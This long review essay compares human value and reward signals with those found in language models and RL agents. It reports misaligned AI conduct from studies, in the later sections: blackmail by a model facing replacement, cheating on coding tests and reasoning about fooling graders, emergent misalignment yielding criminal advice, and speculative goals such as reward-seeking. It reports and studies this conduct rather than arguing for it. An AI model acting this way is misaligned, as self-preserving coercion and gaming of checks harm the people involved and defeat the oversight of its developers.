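Models' priorities have a good deal in common with people's. Across cultures, people tend to rank caring for those close to them high and dominance low. According to the review *Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025), models similarly favour benevolence, universalism, conformity and security over power and achievement.

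Models seem to exaggerate common human values. *Lessons Without Borders?* (2026) compared the morals that people and models drew from stories. The models over-represented values that were common in the human answers, such as security and benevolence, and under-represented rarer ones, such as power and hedonism. A model that gives the most popular answer to every question can end up with a combination of values that hardly anyone holds.

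This may help to explain a result from *Do LLMs Have Values?* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which compared 106 models with about 95,000 respondents to the World Values Survey on ten of Schwartz's values. Most of the models were further from their nearest country than any two countries were from each other. However, an unusual person could also be that far from every national average, so the distances alone don't show that the models are outside the human range. The paper also found that many models' answers varied less than the answers of people within any country, but one person asked repeatedly would presumably vary less than a country too.

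Asking a model to represent a particular culture doesn't reliably solve the problem. In *An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM* (2025), models asked to represent different countries gave them all similar values, which were near the middle of the scale on most dimensions and differed markedly from the survey data. Khan and colleagues used software to optimise their prompts, but the models' answers were still nearly twice as far from people's answers as different countries' answers were from each other.

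The models' political preferences are tightly clustered too, and Mazeika and colleagues describe them as left-leaning. They propose using a citizens' assembly, a representative group of the public, to decide which preferences a model should have. To test this, they had one language model play American citizens with profiles drawn from census data, then trained a smaller model, Llama-3.1-8B, on the resulting votes. The smaller model's agreement with the majority rose from 73% to 91% on questions it hadn't seen. Only six simulated citizens voted on each question, so the assembly was a poor substitute for the American public and a worse one for humanity. But training changed the model's stated preferences without changing its size, so size alone can't determine whose values a model expresses.

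## Reward and goal signals in human brains and in trained networks

Training a model on simulated votes changed the preferences it stated. But stated preferences don't reveal what inside a model, if anything, ranks one outcome above another. Some researchers look for these evaluative signals directly, in language models and in small agents that play games. To say whether the signals resemble ours, we need to know which ones human brains use, and neuroscientists disagree about that.

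### Dopamine and surprise

The best-known part of the human picture concerns learning. In 1997 the neuroscientists Wolfram Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague argued that cells which release dopamine signal a reward prediction error, meaning how much better or worse things have just turned out than expected. Reinforcement-learning researchers already had a formula for this, the temporal-difference (TD) error:

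δ = r + γ · V(s′) − V(s)

Here r is the reward just received. V(s) is the value of the previous situation, meaning the total reward the learner expected from then on, and V(s′) is the value of the new one. The discount γ, usually a little below 1, makes later rewards count for less.

Suppose a thirsty monkey sits in a quiet room and expects little, so V(s) is 0.2. A light that usually precedes juice comes on, and the new situation is worth 0.8. No juice has arrived yet, so r is 0. With γ = 0.9, the error is 0 + 0.9 × 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.52, and the dopamine cells should become more active although the monkey hasn't drunk anything. The learner also raises its estimate for the quiet room, to about 0.25 if it corrects a tenth of the error at each step. When juice worth 1 arrives and nothing follows it, the error is 1 − 0.8 = 0.2. If the juice never comes, the error is −0.8 and the cells should fall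 quiet.

*Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in Large Language Models* (Demircan, Saanum and colleagues, 2024) cites experiments in several species that link dopamine to signals of this kind. But the formula doesn't specify what counts as a reward. According to Byrnes, inborn drives determine that in people.

### One scale for everything, or none

On the common-currency view, the brain chooses between very different things, such as an apple and a train ticket, by first giving each a value on a single scale and then picking the larger. *Representations of Value in the Brain* explains that this idea is appealing because fully consistent choices require such a scale, so if people choose consistently, one would expect to find it somewhere in the nervous system. Levy and Glimcher (2012) and Bartra and colleagues (2013) are standard references for the view, which places the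 scale mainly in the orbitofrontal cortex, just above the eyes, and the neighbouring ventromedial prefrontal cortex.

Considerable evidence suggests that these areas carry information about value. *Incomparability and Incommensurability in Choice* questions the idea of a common currency, but accepts that activity there reflects how much people value money, smells, tastes, attractive faces and beautiful scenery. It describes an experiment in which part of the region tracked the rate at which people traded money against attractive faces. The activity also changes with need. According to *Theory Change in Cognitive Neurobiology*, some orbitofrontal cells that respond to the smell associated with a juice respond less once the animal has drunk its fill of that juice.

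It is less clear that choices depend on these signals. *Economic and social values in the brain* associates problems in the ventromedial area with apathy, indecision and poor economic decisions. Electrical stimulation of the orbitofrontal cortex can bias choices, but experiments that damaged or silenced the area gave conflicting results, as *Orbitofrontal cortex control of striatum leads economic decision-making* reports. The titles *Values encoded in orbitofrontal cortex are causally related to economic choices* and *Medial orbitofrontal inactivation does not affect economic choice* seem to conflict, though the second concerns only the medial part of the area. *Is the core function of orbitofrontal cortex to signal values* (Zhou, Gardner and Schoenbaum, 2021) notes that simple choices don't require the area when the chooser has experienced the values directly.

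Hayden and Niv (2021), in *The case against economic values in the orbitofrontal cortex*, go further and doubt that the brain routinely uses such values anywhere. They accept that people can calculate a value when they need one, but think people usually take shortcuts. Someone looking for a flat might compare the candidates on price, and consider size only if the prices are close. In experiments where people choose which facts to uncover, they tend to compare all the options on one attribute before moving to the next, instead of adding up everything about one option. Rules like this can produce circular preferences, which are impossible if every option is ranked on a single scale.

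Hayden and Niv also reinterpret the recordings. In the original study of value cells in the orbitofrontal cortex, the cells responded weakly to an option when the alternative was better and strongly when the alternative was worse. A signal that encoded only the option's own value wouldn't change with the alternative. Valuable things also attract more attention and prompt more vigorous action, so a cell that tracks either will appear to track value. Hayden and Niv propose a stricter test. If cells encode value on a common scale, two offers of 0.05 ml of juice should together produce much the same activity as one offer of 0.10 ml. They knew of no one who had tried this.

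Their alternative is that brains learn tendencies to act. Suppose four actions bring 1, 2, 3 and 3 drops of juice. A learner that adjusts only its tendencies can end up with weights of 0, 0, 1 and 0. It always gets the most juice available, but its weights don't show that the fourth action is as good as the third, or that the second is better than the first. This account is compatible with dopamine acting as a prediction error. In a standard design called the "actor-critic", the learner has two parts, and neither stores a value for each option. One part estimates how good each *situation* is and computes the error, and the other uses the error to strengthen or weaken tendencies.

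The experiment that supports them best had people learn which of two options brought a reward more often and, separately, which of two others brought a punishment less often. When they then had to choose between the worse option from the first pair and the better option from the second, they tended to pick the one that sometimes punished them. This would be very odd if people had stored how good each option was, but it makes sense if they had learned to favour one option in each pair.

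Many human goals are not much like getting a drop of juice. A child may decide to throw balls into a bin from behind a line just for fun. In 2025, Guy Davidson and colleagues proposed modeling such goals as small programs that take in a record of what someone did and return a score. The programs are built from reusable parts, such as a condition on where the ball lands and another on what has to happen first. The score alone doesn't capture what the goal is about.

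So "human-like" is ambiguous when it describes an evaluative signal. A network that gave every outcome a fixed score would resemble a person on the common-currency view but not on Hayden and Niv's. Mazeika and colleagues found that more capable models have fewer circular preferences, which could make them more or less like us, depending on which view is right. GPT-4o was also arguably behaving like a person when it ranked countries on one answer scale but expressed no preference on another. Hayden and Niv cite evidence that people's valuations also depend on the method used to elicit them, perhaps because people construct many preferences only when asked.

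### Prediction errors in a language model

Demircan and colleagues looked for TD errors in Llama 3 70B, a language model from Meta with 70 billion parameters. They described a simple game in the prompt and told the model to maximise its reward. Llama chose left or right to reach one of two states, chose again, and received a reward that depended on both choices. Over 30 rounds, the first seven random, it often found the best route. Its parameters stayed fixed, so it could learn only from the record of earlier rounds in the prompt.

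The team then fitted several simple learners to Llama's choices. The best fit was Q-learning, which uses TD errors to update a value for each action in each situation. It fit the choices better than a version that used only immediate rewards, and much better than a rule that repeated past actions.

To look inside the model, they trained sparse autoencoders, small networks that express a layer's activity as a combination of features, only a few of which are active at once. One feature in the 34th of Llama's 80 blocks of layers had a correlation of 0.58 with the TD errors of the fitted Q-learner. Switching it off made Llama play significantly worse and less like a Q-learner. Switching off the least correlated feature in the same block did not make it play less like one. When they forced the TD feature to a strongly negative value, later layers also tracked values and errors less well.

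This is good causal evidence that Llama uses something like a prediction error, but it doesn't show that Llama wanted the reward. In a second task, Llama read about a separate Q-learning agent's moves in a 5 × 5 grid and had to predict the next one. Features in Llama tracked the other agent's errors even more closely, with correlations of at least 0.75, and removing four of them made Llama's predictions clearly worse. Nothing in this task rewarded Llama for reaching the goal square. In a third task, which had no rewards at all, Llama read a random walk through 15 connected points and learned which points tended to follow which. The researchers again found features that resembled TD errors.

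The same kind of calculation therefore helped the model pursue a reward when prompted to, understand another agent's pursuit of one, and learn a map. It served as an evaluative signal in the first game, but in the second it represented what the other agent was pursuing, which is closer to a value concept. The feature appears to be part of a general method for learning from sequences, so we can learn little from it about what, if anything, a model is steered towards when no prompt sets a goal.

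### Neurons that predict success

In *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026) define the value of a partly written answer as the chance that the model will finish it correctly. Unlike Llama's game rewards, this value concerns the model's own work. They trained a probe to estimate it from a layer's activity before the model had written anything, then removed the probe's least important inputs. The probe did about as well with fewer than 1% of the layer's units, which they call "value neurons".

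Removing them had dramatic effects. In a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model that researchers had trained with reinforcement learning, Xu and colleagues set the top 1% of value neurons in one layer to zero and gave the model a set of 500 maths problems:

| Units set to zero | Average accuracy over four layers |
|---|---|
| None | 75.2% |
| Random 1% | 74.6% |
| 1% chosen by the most damaging alternative method | 65.8% |
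| Value neurons | 20.3% |

The damage was also fairly specific. In another test, accuracy on a set of easier maths problems fell from 93.0% to 52.8%, while accuracy on two factual recall tests changed by less than four percentage points.

Xu and colleagues call this causal evidence preliminary. The units they chose may overlap with those that have unusually large activity, and removing such units could disrupt reasoning whatever they represent. A collapse in accuracy also doesn't show what the signal was for. A more informative test would raise the signal while the model was following a bad line of reasoning and check whether it stuck to that line. Value neurons aren't especially good at predicting success either. They scored a randomly chosen success higher than a randomly chosen failure 67% of the time on average, compared with 62% for question length alone. For the smallest of the four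 models in that comparison, question length did better on both tests.

The study also describes "dopamine neurons", which follow changes in the chance of success from one paragraph to the next. If a paragraph raises the chance from 0.3 to 0.8, the prediction error is about 0.5. In one example, a unit peaked when the model found a key logical step, and in another it dipped when the model made a mistake. The researchers trained and tested the probe only on changes larger than 0.3, so it may miss smaller ones. When they used its estimates to choose among four possible next steps, average accuracy was 72.3%, compared with 66.1% for choosing at random. But the researchers' search procedure made the choice, so this doesn't show that the model itself uses the signal to choose.

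Even a reliable internal signal of whether an answer is going well wouldn't reveal a model's aim, because a model that aims only to pass grading would also need such a signal to predict the grader's verdict.

### Emotion concepts and what they change

Anthropic has gone further in changing a model's internal signals and observing what the model does. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 1,200 short stories for each of 171 emotions. For each emotion, they averaged the model's activity over the stories, subtracted the average for all the emotions, and removed patterns that are also common in neutral text. This gave them an "emotion vector", a direction in the model's activity that corresponds to an emotion such as desperation.

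The vectors respond to more than emotional words. In one test, a user cheerfully reported taking the painkiller Tylenol and asked for more. Two versions of the message differed only in the dose, which was either 1,000 or 8,000 milligrams. The "terrified" vector was more active in the later layers for the dangerous dose of 8,000 milligrams.

People's ratings of emotions vary mainly in valence (how pleasant an emotion is) and arousal (how intense it is). The two main dimensions of the vectors matched these ratings fairly well, with correlations of 0.81 for valence and 0.66 for arousal across the 45 emotions with human ratings. These correlations are evidence of similarity, and the interventions then tested whether the vectors affect the model's choices.

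Sofroniew and colleagues asked the model to choose between pairs of 64 activities, from being trusted with something important to helping someone defraud the elderly, and gave each activity an Elo score, like a chess player's rating. Activities that activated the "blissful" vector tended to score higher. Adding that vector while the model read an activity's description raised its score by 212 points on average. On the usual Elo scale, an activity with a 212-point lead over another is chosen about 77% of the time. Adding the "hostile" vector lowered scores by 303 points.

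This is closer to an evaluative signal than the probes in *Utility Engineering*, which only decoded a preference. However, adding "blissful" to the description may just change what the model takes the activity to be. A person told that a chore is blissful would also choose it more often, without any change in what they value.

The effects on misconduct are harder to explain this way. In one fictional scenario, an AI assistant learns that it is about to be replaced and that the executive in charge is having an affair. An early version of Sonnet 4.5 blackmailed the executive in 22% of runs. Adding a modest amount of the "desperate" vector raised the rate to 72%, and subtracting the same amount lowered it to zero. In another test, the model had to write code that could pass its tests only by cheating. Moving the "desperate" vector from strongly negative to strongly positive raised the rate of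 cheating from about 5% to about 70%. The "calm" vector had the opposite effect in both tests. Some of the cheating with the "desperate" vector added contained no visible trace of emotion, so the vector wasn't simply making the text sound more agitated.

Adding either "happy" or "sad" made blackmail less common, so a single scale from bad to good can't account for these results. A little anger increased blackmail, but a lot made the model expose the affair to the whole company, which left it nothing to bargain with. People will recognise that pattern, and it looks more like a set of emotions with different effects than like one common currency.

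However, these vectors don't seem to supply the model's aims. The desperation vector made the model less careful about following the rules as it pursued an aim the situation had already suggested, such as passing the tests or avoiding replacement. In that respect, its effect is more like a change of mood than a change of goal.

A deeper objection is that the emotions may not be the model's own. *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) argues that human text already contains a rich arrangement of emotion concepts, which a model can learn without having emotions. Steering doesn't rule this out, because altering the concepts a model uses to predict text will change what it writes either way. On this view, evidence of the model's own emotions would be a state that tracks its history and circumstances and that human emotion concepts can't fully explain.

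Sofroniew and colleagues agree that the vectors probably come from learning to model characters, but they don't think this makes them unimportant. A language model works by acting out the character of an assistant, so whatever motivates the character affects what the model does. They seem right about this as far as behaviour is concerned. If a model commits blackmail because its character is desperate, the victim is harmed whether or not the model itself is desperate. But a character's feelings can change with the story, which makes them a poor candidate for a learned objective that persists across situations.

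### A goal inside a maze-solving agent

The clearest example of researchers finding and moving a goal inside a network comes from a far simpler system. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) studied a 3.5-million-parameter network that others had trained by reinforcement learning to reach a piece of cheese in a maze. During training, the cheese was always near the top-right corner. When the cheese could be anywhere, the network sometimes went to it and sometimes to the corner, a failure known as goal misgeneralisation.

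Across about 5,000 mazes, three measures of distance correctly predicted the network's choice of goal 82.4% of the time, compared with 71.4% for always guessing the cheese. The network was more likely to go for the cheese when the cheese was close in a straight line, even after accounting for the length of the path. A mix of goals activated by nearby objects is roughly what shard theory would predict. Alex Turner, who helped develop the theory, was one of the researchers on this study.

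About halfway through the network, activity forms 128 grids, or channels, that roughly correspond to the layout of the maze. In eleven of these channels, the active spot followed the cheese. To test whether the network used these eleven, Mini and colleagues replaced the activity in them with activity from other mazes. The network's preferred move where the routes divided changed in 11% of cases when the cheese was in the same place in the other maze, and in 40% when it was somewhere else.

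The researchers could also redirect the network by setting one number in one channel, out of 32,768 numbers at that stage, to a large positive value. The network then often headed for the corresponding part of the maze and ignored the real cheese. A probe alone couldn't show whether the network sought cheese or avoided it, because either kind of network would need to represent the cheese's location. But editing the channel in a network that avoided cheese should drive it away from the chosen spot. This network went toward the spot, so the channel was working as a destination.

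The edits gave only partial control. They worked less well for places far from the route to the top-right corner, so the old location still influenced where the network went. Editing all eleven channels helped only slightly more than editing one, and moving the real cheese worked better than either, which suggests that the network also tracks the cheese in other ways and that even a network this small does not represent its goal in a single place.

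### Planning that nobody built in

The maze agent always has the whole maze in view. Simmons-Edler, Berg and colleagues (2025), in *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis*, put their agents in a harder world called ForageWorld. An agent sees a 9 × 11 patch of a 96 × 96 arena and has to find food and water, sleep, and avoid predators. At each step its reward is

R = 0.1 × (1 + sign(health − 5) + sign(food − 5) + sign(drink − 5) + sign(energy − 5)),

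where sign is 1 for a positive number and −1 for a negative one. An agent with all four above 5 earns 0.5 a step, and one that lets its food drop below 5 earns 0.3. So the reward depends on something like bodily needs, which makes it more like an animal's than a test score is.

The agents have a recurrent network, whose activity at each step feeds into the next, giving them a memory. They have no built-in planner or separate model of the world. In a new arena, they first explored in widening loops, similar to those ants and bees make around a nest, and later returned directly to places where they had found food. They preferred places where they had eaten less often and avoided those where they had met more predators.

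Simmons-Edler and colleagues describe this behaviour as planning-like. To look for plans inside the network, they trained a simple decoder to predict the agent's position some number of steps later from the network's current activity. But habits can also make a path predictable, so an intervention like the one in the maze study would provide stronger evidence of planning. Training also rewarded some agents for estimating their own position, and agents without this reward did worse in large arenas.

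### How the two sides compare

The signals in brains and trained networks differ a good deal in how long they last. A person can stay hungry all afternoon while thinking about other things, but Claude's emotion vectors mostly follow the passage the model is reading or about to write. Sofroniew and colleagues looked for a more lasting signal by training a classifier on dialogues in which characters hid their feelings or talked about unrelated matters. The classifier picked the right emotion out of 15 in up to 83% of test cases, but on ordinary documents it responded most strongly to passages with little emotional content. The researchers suspect it had learned quirks of the dialogues. Because the model can look back at earlier text, it may be able to recompute a character's emotion when needed instead of keeping it active.

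They also found no emotion vectors reserved for the assistant. The model had one set of representations for whoever was speaking and another for the other party, whichever two characters were involved. People also think about other people's fear, but each person has a body of their own that can be in danger. The ForageWorld agents are closer to people in this respect, since each agent's hunger affects only itself and its memory carries over from step to step.

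Prediction errors also have different effects in brains and language models. Dopamine is thought to change the connections between brain cells, so that what someone learns today affects what they do next year. Llama's TD feature influenced later choices in the same prompt but did not change the model's parameters, so nothing learned in that prompt would carry over to a new conversation.

The signals in the networks take the form of directions, small groups of units and grids, while the brain studies describe cells whose responses often depend on the alternatives. It is hard to say whether these are the same at some more abstract level. The juice test that Hayden and Niv proposed would be fairly easy to adapt for a language model, since researchers can record all of its activity and offer it any combination of goods.

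### Likeness from learning and likeness from text

Some of the resemblance probably comes from the systems solving a similar problem. Any system that learns from delayed rewards benefits from comparing its earlier expectations with its current ones, so brains, Q-learners and Llama could all arrive at something like a TD error. This supports the idea that different learners converge on a method of learning. Sharing that method doesn't make their objectives alike, because the formula works equally well for juice, correct answers and the moves of another agent.

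The emotional resemblance is more specifically human, and much of it seems to come from text. *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model* (Hollowell, 2026) repeated part of Anthropic's study using Gemma 2 27B, a Google model that had only been pretrained. The model's emotion representations had a correlation of 0.72 with human ratings of valence, so this resemblance doesn't require training as an assistant. The match for arousal was less reliable, and Hollowell doesn't count it as replicated. Much of the arrangement of these representations was already present in the token embeddings, the fixed lists of numbers that represent words and parts of words before the model's first layer. Those numbers largely reflect how people use the words.

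Later training changes how strongly the vectors respond. Compared with its pretrained version, the finished Sonnet 4.5 had more activity in vectors such as "brooding" and "reflective" and less in "playful" and "spiteful". But the two versions mostly preferred the same activities, so the developers had apparently adjusted a character that the model could already play. The exception was that the finished model had a weaker preference for harmful activities.

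Little of this work examines the effect of scale. The 8-billion-parameter version of Llama played the two-choice game at about chance level, so Demircan and colleagues examined TD features only in the larger version. Their results don't show whether the smaller model lacks the signal or has it but fails to use it. In ForageWorld, agents with much smaller networks performed worse, but that comparison did not cover the form of their goals. Xu and colleagues found value neurons in models with 0.8 to 14 billion parameters but did not test for a trend with size.

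*The Geometry of Emotion Representations Across Scale, Depth, and Instruction Tuning* (2026) compared Gemma 2 models with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters, each before and after instruction tuning. Vectors built from the token embeddings alone had correlations with human valence ratings of between 0.48 and 0.51 in all six models, so this part of the resemblance hardly depended on size. Correlations with arousal ratings were much weaker, between 0.12 and 0.18, and none was statistically significant, so any match the models achieve on arousal has to come from later processing.

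Small models can also match human valence ratings about as well as Claude does. *Where Do Models Find Happiness?* (2026) reports correlations of 0.76 and 0.83 for two small open-weight models, Apertus-8B and Gemma-4-E4B. Each figure comes from the model's best layer, so it somewhat overstates the match. Valence was clearest in Gemma's early layers and faded later, while in Apertus it appeared only around the middle layers. The arousal results depended heavily on which model had written the stories used to find the vectors.

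A better way to separate the two sources of likeness would be to look for emotion-like states in agents that have never seen human text. Agents in ForageWorld already face hunger and predators. If their internal states varied mainly with how good and how urgent their situation was, and if larger agents showed this pattern more clearly, human text couldn't explain the likeness.

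## Whether human text or reinforcement learning sets the objective

A developer with more computing power can use it for pretraining or reinforcement learning. If pretraining largely determines a finished model's objectives, more pretraining might give the model human aims as well as human knowledge, as Cannell's argument suggests. If reinforcement learning determines them, a larger model may just become better at earning high scores.

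### How much of the training is reinforcement learning

Frontier developers rarely publish how they divide their compute. Epoch AI's account of GPT-5 suggests that post-training compute was growing quickly in 2025, but from a low base. Experiments on small models give some idea of which split works best. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) fixed the total compute and varied the split between pretraining and reinforcement learning. When total compute was low, the best split gave nearly all of it to pretraining, because reinforcement learning achieves little with a weak starting model. As total compute increased, the best share for reinforcement learning rose from 5% to 32% in a 20-million-parameter model.

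Larger models in the same study gained less by one measure, the chance that at least one of 16 attempts is correct. Extra reinforcement learning hardly raised this chance and sometimes lowered it slightly. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance is 1 − (1 − p)¹⁶, which is above 99% when p is 0.3. A model could therefore improve from 30% to 80% on single attempts with almost no change in this measure. The results suggest that reinforcement learning mostly made the models more reliable at things they could already do.

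Neither result shows how developers train frontier models, which are thousands of times larger. A training stage's share of compute is also a poor measure of its influence on a model's aims, since even a short stage could turn the helper into the passer.

Some people who are hopeful about training on human text worry about the growth of reinforcement learning. They expect more text to keep improving a model's moral understanding, because text records how people reason about right and wrong as well as what they conclude. A little further training might then be enough to bring out a serious and decent character. But large-scale reinforcement learning needs scores that developers can produce easily, such as whether code passes its tests. These scores cover a narrow part of what people care about, and training also reinforces any trick that earns a high score without doing what developers intended.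 On this view, developers have moved from a kind of scaling that favoured human-like aims to one that looks more like what Yudkowsky and Soares describe.

The argument is plausible, but it leaves open how much of what a model learns in pretraining remains after reinforcement learning. Networks trained only by reinforcement learning, without human games, have reached superhuman strength at chess and Go, and their aims can't have come from human text. A language model, however, has already been trained on a great deal of human text when reinforcement learning begins.

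### Six candidate goals

*AI Goals Forecast* (Kokotajlo, 2025) lists the goals that such a mixture of training might produce. The list accompanies *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid AI progress, and concerns Agent-3, an imagined system that can do the work of human research engineers. Three of the scenario's authors estimated how likely each kind of goal was to feature prominently in Agent-3's behaviour. The estimates can add up to more than 100% because a system could have several goals.

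| Candidate | What the system would aim at | Estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Written specification | Following the developer's written rules, even when breaking them would score better | 5–40% |
| Developers' intentions | Doing what the developers meant, even when the rules say something else | 15–40% |
| A distorted version of either | For example, a kind of "honesty" that allows statements that are true but misleading | 40–70% |
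| Reward | Earning high scores, or doing whatever would have earned them in training | 5–50% |
| Proxies | Things that went along with reward in training, such as gaining resources | 50–80% |
| Other goals | Anything else, including roles learned from science fiction and conclusions from the system's own moral reasoning | 50–90% |

All three also gave at least 80% to what Kokotajlo calls an if-else compromise, in which the system pursues one goal in some circumstances and a different one in others. He compares this to someone who thinks of themselves as an altruist but in practice works on their career until they come across a drowning child.

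The ranges are wide, and Kokotajlo says he and his colleagues are extremely uncertain. The list is still useful because the candidates would lead to different behaviour. A system that seeks reward should behave worse when cheating would raise its score, whereas one that has taken on a villain's role should behave badly even when there is nothing to score.

Kokotajlo's main argument for the reward candidate is that a system with any other aim will sometimes score lower than one that cares only about its score, and training will keep correcting this. But other aims may rarely conflict with scoring well, and training is finite. Most people also learn from rewards without becoming obsessed with their own reward signals.

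He also suggests how the two kinds of training might interact. Pretraining teaches a model to play many roles, and training it to follow instructions settles it into one, probably close to the role its developers intended. Long reinforcement learning on independent work then distorts that role. For instance, the model might come to count fewer things as dishonest because a strict idea of honesty got in the way of finishing tasks. This was speculation in April 2025, but experiments have since tested parts of it.

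### Bad code and bad characters

In 2025, Betley and colleagues found that a narrow change in training could broadly change a model's behavior. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for help with Python code, paired with assistant replies that contained security flaws. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. Researchers call this emergent misalignment.

*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) notes that the effect was strongest in GPT-4o and one of the Qwen models. It didn't appear when the replies contained secure code or when the training examples presented the insecure code as educational. So producing flawed code wasn't enough to change the model's general conduct. The change also depended on what the circumstances implied about whoever was producing the code.

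Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, repeated the experiment at OpenAI and extended it to bad advice in eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance. They tested each model on 44 unrelated prompts and counted an answer as misaligned only if it showed intent to harm or control people, or promoted something illegal or unethical. Bad advice in each field produced broad misalignment. A model trained on incorrect car maintenance advice told a user who needed money quickly to rob a bank, start a Ponzi scheme or counterfeit money. Subtle errors in the training data caused slightly more misalignment than obvious ones.

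These models had learned by copying thousands of bad answers, which may have carried a lot of information about the kind of assistant that would write them. Wang and colleagues therefore also trained OpenAI's o3-mini with reinforcement learning, using a grader that rewarded inaccurate answers. A score contains far less information than a written answer, but this training caused broad misalignment too. Some models mentioned a "bad boy persona" in their written reasoning. Wang and colleagues suggest that general misalignment is easy to specify because the model already has a representation of it. If so, a reward can trigger misconduct whose content comes from human text.

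To find that representation, they used a sparse autoencoder trained on part of GPT-4o's pretraining data:

1. They recorded which features were active before and after the harmful fine-tuning.
2. From 2.1 million features, they selected 1,000 whose activity had risen.
3. They added each feature to the original model's activity and measured how misaligned its answers became, keeping the share of incoherent answers to 10% or less.
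4. They kept the ten features with the strongest effects and looked at the text that activated them.

The most powerful feature responded mainly to toxic speech by morally questionable characters, so Wang and colleagues called it the "toxic persona". Adding it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it from the misaligned models suppressed their bad behavior. Several other features related to sarcasm and satire. The toxic persona led to more illegal suggestions but not more factual errors, while a satire feature did produce factual errors.

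Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar features in four open models. Strengthening a single feature in an aligned model made as many as 62% of its answers misaligned, and intervening on features in misaligned models returned their rate of misaligned answers almost to its original level. The researchers then searched a million web documents from a pretraining collection for the causal features and found recurring stories about villains, domination and harmful agents. This is good evidence that human writing contains the pattern, but proving that these stories produced the features would require training a model without the stories.

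The misalignment was also easy to undo. After Wang and colleagues retrained the insecure-code model on 120 examples of secure code, it gave only one doubtful answer. Retraining on a similar amount of good health advice reduced misaligned answers to 0.5%, although that model remained more likely to write insecure code than the one retrained on secure code. This looks more like a change of role than a deeply fixed objective, because a goal that a model would pursue across very different situations ought to be harder to remove with health advice.

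### What the persona account predicts

*The Persona Selection Model* (2026), by Anthropic researchers Marks, Lindsey and Olah, offers an explanation of these results. It proposes that pretraining teaches a model to simulate many characters, including real people, fictional people and fictional AIs. Post-training then selects and refines one of them, called the Assistant. Each training example is evidence about what the Assistant is like.

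Bayes' rule gives a rough idea of how this could work. Suppose a model starts with a 99% chance that the Assistant is conscientious and a 1% chance that it is malicious. Suppose also that a conscientious assistant would put a security flaw into code unasked 1% of the time and a malicious one 80% of the time. After one such example, the odds that the Assistant is malicious are

(0.01 / 0.99) × (0.80 / 0.01) ≈ 0.81,

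which is a probability of about 45%. After a second example it is over 98%. But if the user had asked for insecure code, both characters would supply it about equally often, and the probability would stay near 1%. That would explain why the educational version of the data did no harm. Developers use the same idea in "inoculation prompting", where they change the prompts in training so that they explicitly request the unwanted behaviour, and the model is less likely to generalise from it.

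These numbers are invented, and Marks and colleagues think it is too strong to treat fine-tuning as only updating on evidence. But they find traces of pretraining in the Assistant's behaviour that are otherwise hard to explain. When they began Claude Opus 4's private reasoning with words about a secret goal it must not reveal, the model continued with "making paperclips". Anthropic's training is very unlikely to have rewarded any such goal, but the paperclip maximiser appears often in writing about dangerous AI.

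*The Assistant Axis* (2026) links a model's default character, the Assistant, to a single direction in the model's internal activity. According to Marks and colleagues, the same direction exists before post-training, when it seems to represent helpful, professional humans. Certain prompts, and even ordinary emotional conversations, can move the model away from the Assistant.

If this account is right, pretraining makes a model's aims human-like in the sense that they come from characters people have written about, many of whom are murderers, swindlers and resentful servants. Marks and colleagues expect dangerous behaviour to come from recognisable traits such as ambition, paranoia and resentment, which would make it easier to understand but not safe. They also cite an experiment in which adding descriptions of well-behaved AIs to the pretraining text produced better-behaved assistants, and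 adding descriptions of badly behaved AIs produced worse-behaved ones. So more text won't necessarily improve a model's aims if it contains more bad examples.

These results mainly support "other goals" on Kokotajlo's list, because he includes roles absorbed from text in that category. They also give some support to the written specification, since post-training might select a character that really follows the specification's rules.

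Marks and colleagues are unsure how much of a model's behaviour the Assistant's character explains. At one extreme, the rest of the network is like an operating system that runs the character and has no aims of its own. At the other, an alien agent only pretends to be the Assistant. They also describe a middle case in which a simple mechanism picks whichever character will do best. A company that trained a model to keep users engaged might get a mechanism that switches characters whenever a user seems bored. The system as a whole would then pursue engagement even though none of its characters wanted it.

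One of their experiments doesn't fit the operating-system view neatly. In a message written as if by a user, they told Claude Sonnet 4.5 that a coin toss would decide whether it got a dice probability problem, which it liked, or a request for help poisoning a city's water. The message broke off just before the result. The model continued it with the result that led to the dice problem 88% of the time and with the other result 1% of the time. The pretrained version usually gave each result a probability of about 50%. Post-training had evidently affected text that didn't belong to the Assistant, although this might be a by-product of learning the Assistant's preferences and not the work of a separate agent.

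More reinforcement learning could make the persona account less accurate. Marks and colleagues think a huge increase would give training more opportunity to build new goal-directed machinery, especially for tasks unlike anything people do, such as directly running hundreds of factories. But adapting the characters a model already has is probably easier. Post-training grew substantially during 2025, and they hadn't noticed the account becoming less useful, though this was an informal impression from working with the models rather than a measurement.

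### When the reward fits more than one goal

Older experiments show what reinforcement learning can do without human text. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to play CoinRun, a video game in which the coin was always at the end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent still ran to the end of the level. This failure is called goal misgeneralisation, and the maze agent that headed for the top-right corner showed it too.

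Kokotajlo thinks the maze agent learned to go to the corner first because some goals are easier for networks to learn than others, and adds that nobody can yet reliably predict which ones. The behaviour of both agents supports the proxy candidate.

A language model has many more concepts from which to build a proxy. Its equivalent of the corner might be "make the tests pass" or "sound confident". The model would probably have learned these concepts from human text, but the reward would have turned them into objectives.

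### Models that cheat on their tests

Reward hacking means exploiting a flaw in the scoring to earn a reward without doing what the score was meant to encourage. A coding model might write a program that recognises the test cases and returns the expected answers, or one that exits before the tests can run. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) reports that modern AI agents often cheat in these ways, sometimes after being told not to, and that they explicitly reason about how to fool the grader. The exploits are also becoming more complicated.

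Reward hacking differs from goal misgeneralisation. A model that hacks its reward gets the reward without producing the result the developer wanted, whereas the CoinRun agent failed to get its reward once the coin had moved. It matters a great deal whether learning to hack coding tasks also changes what the model does elsewhere.

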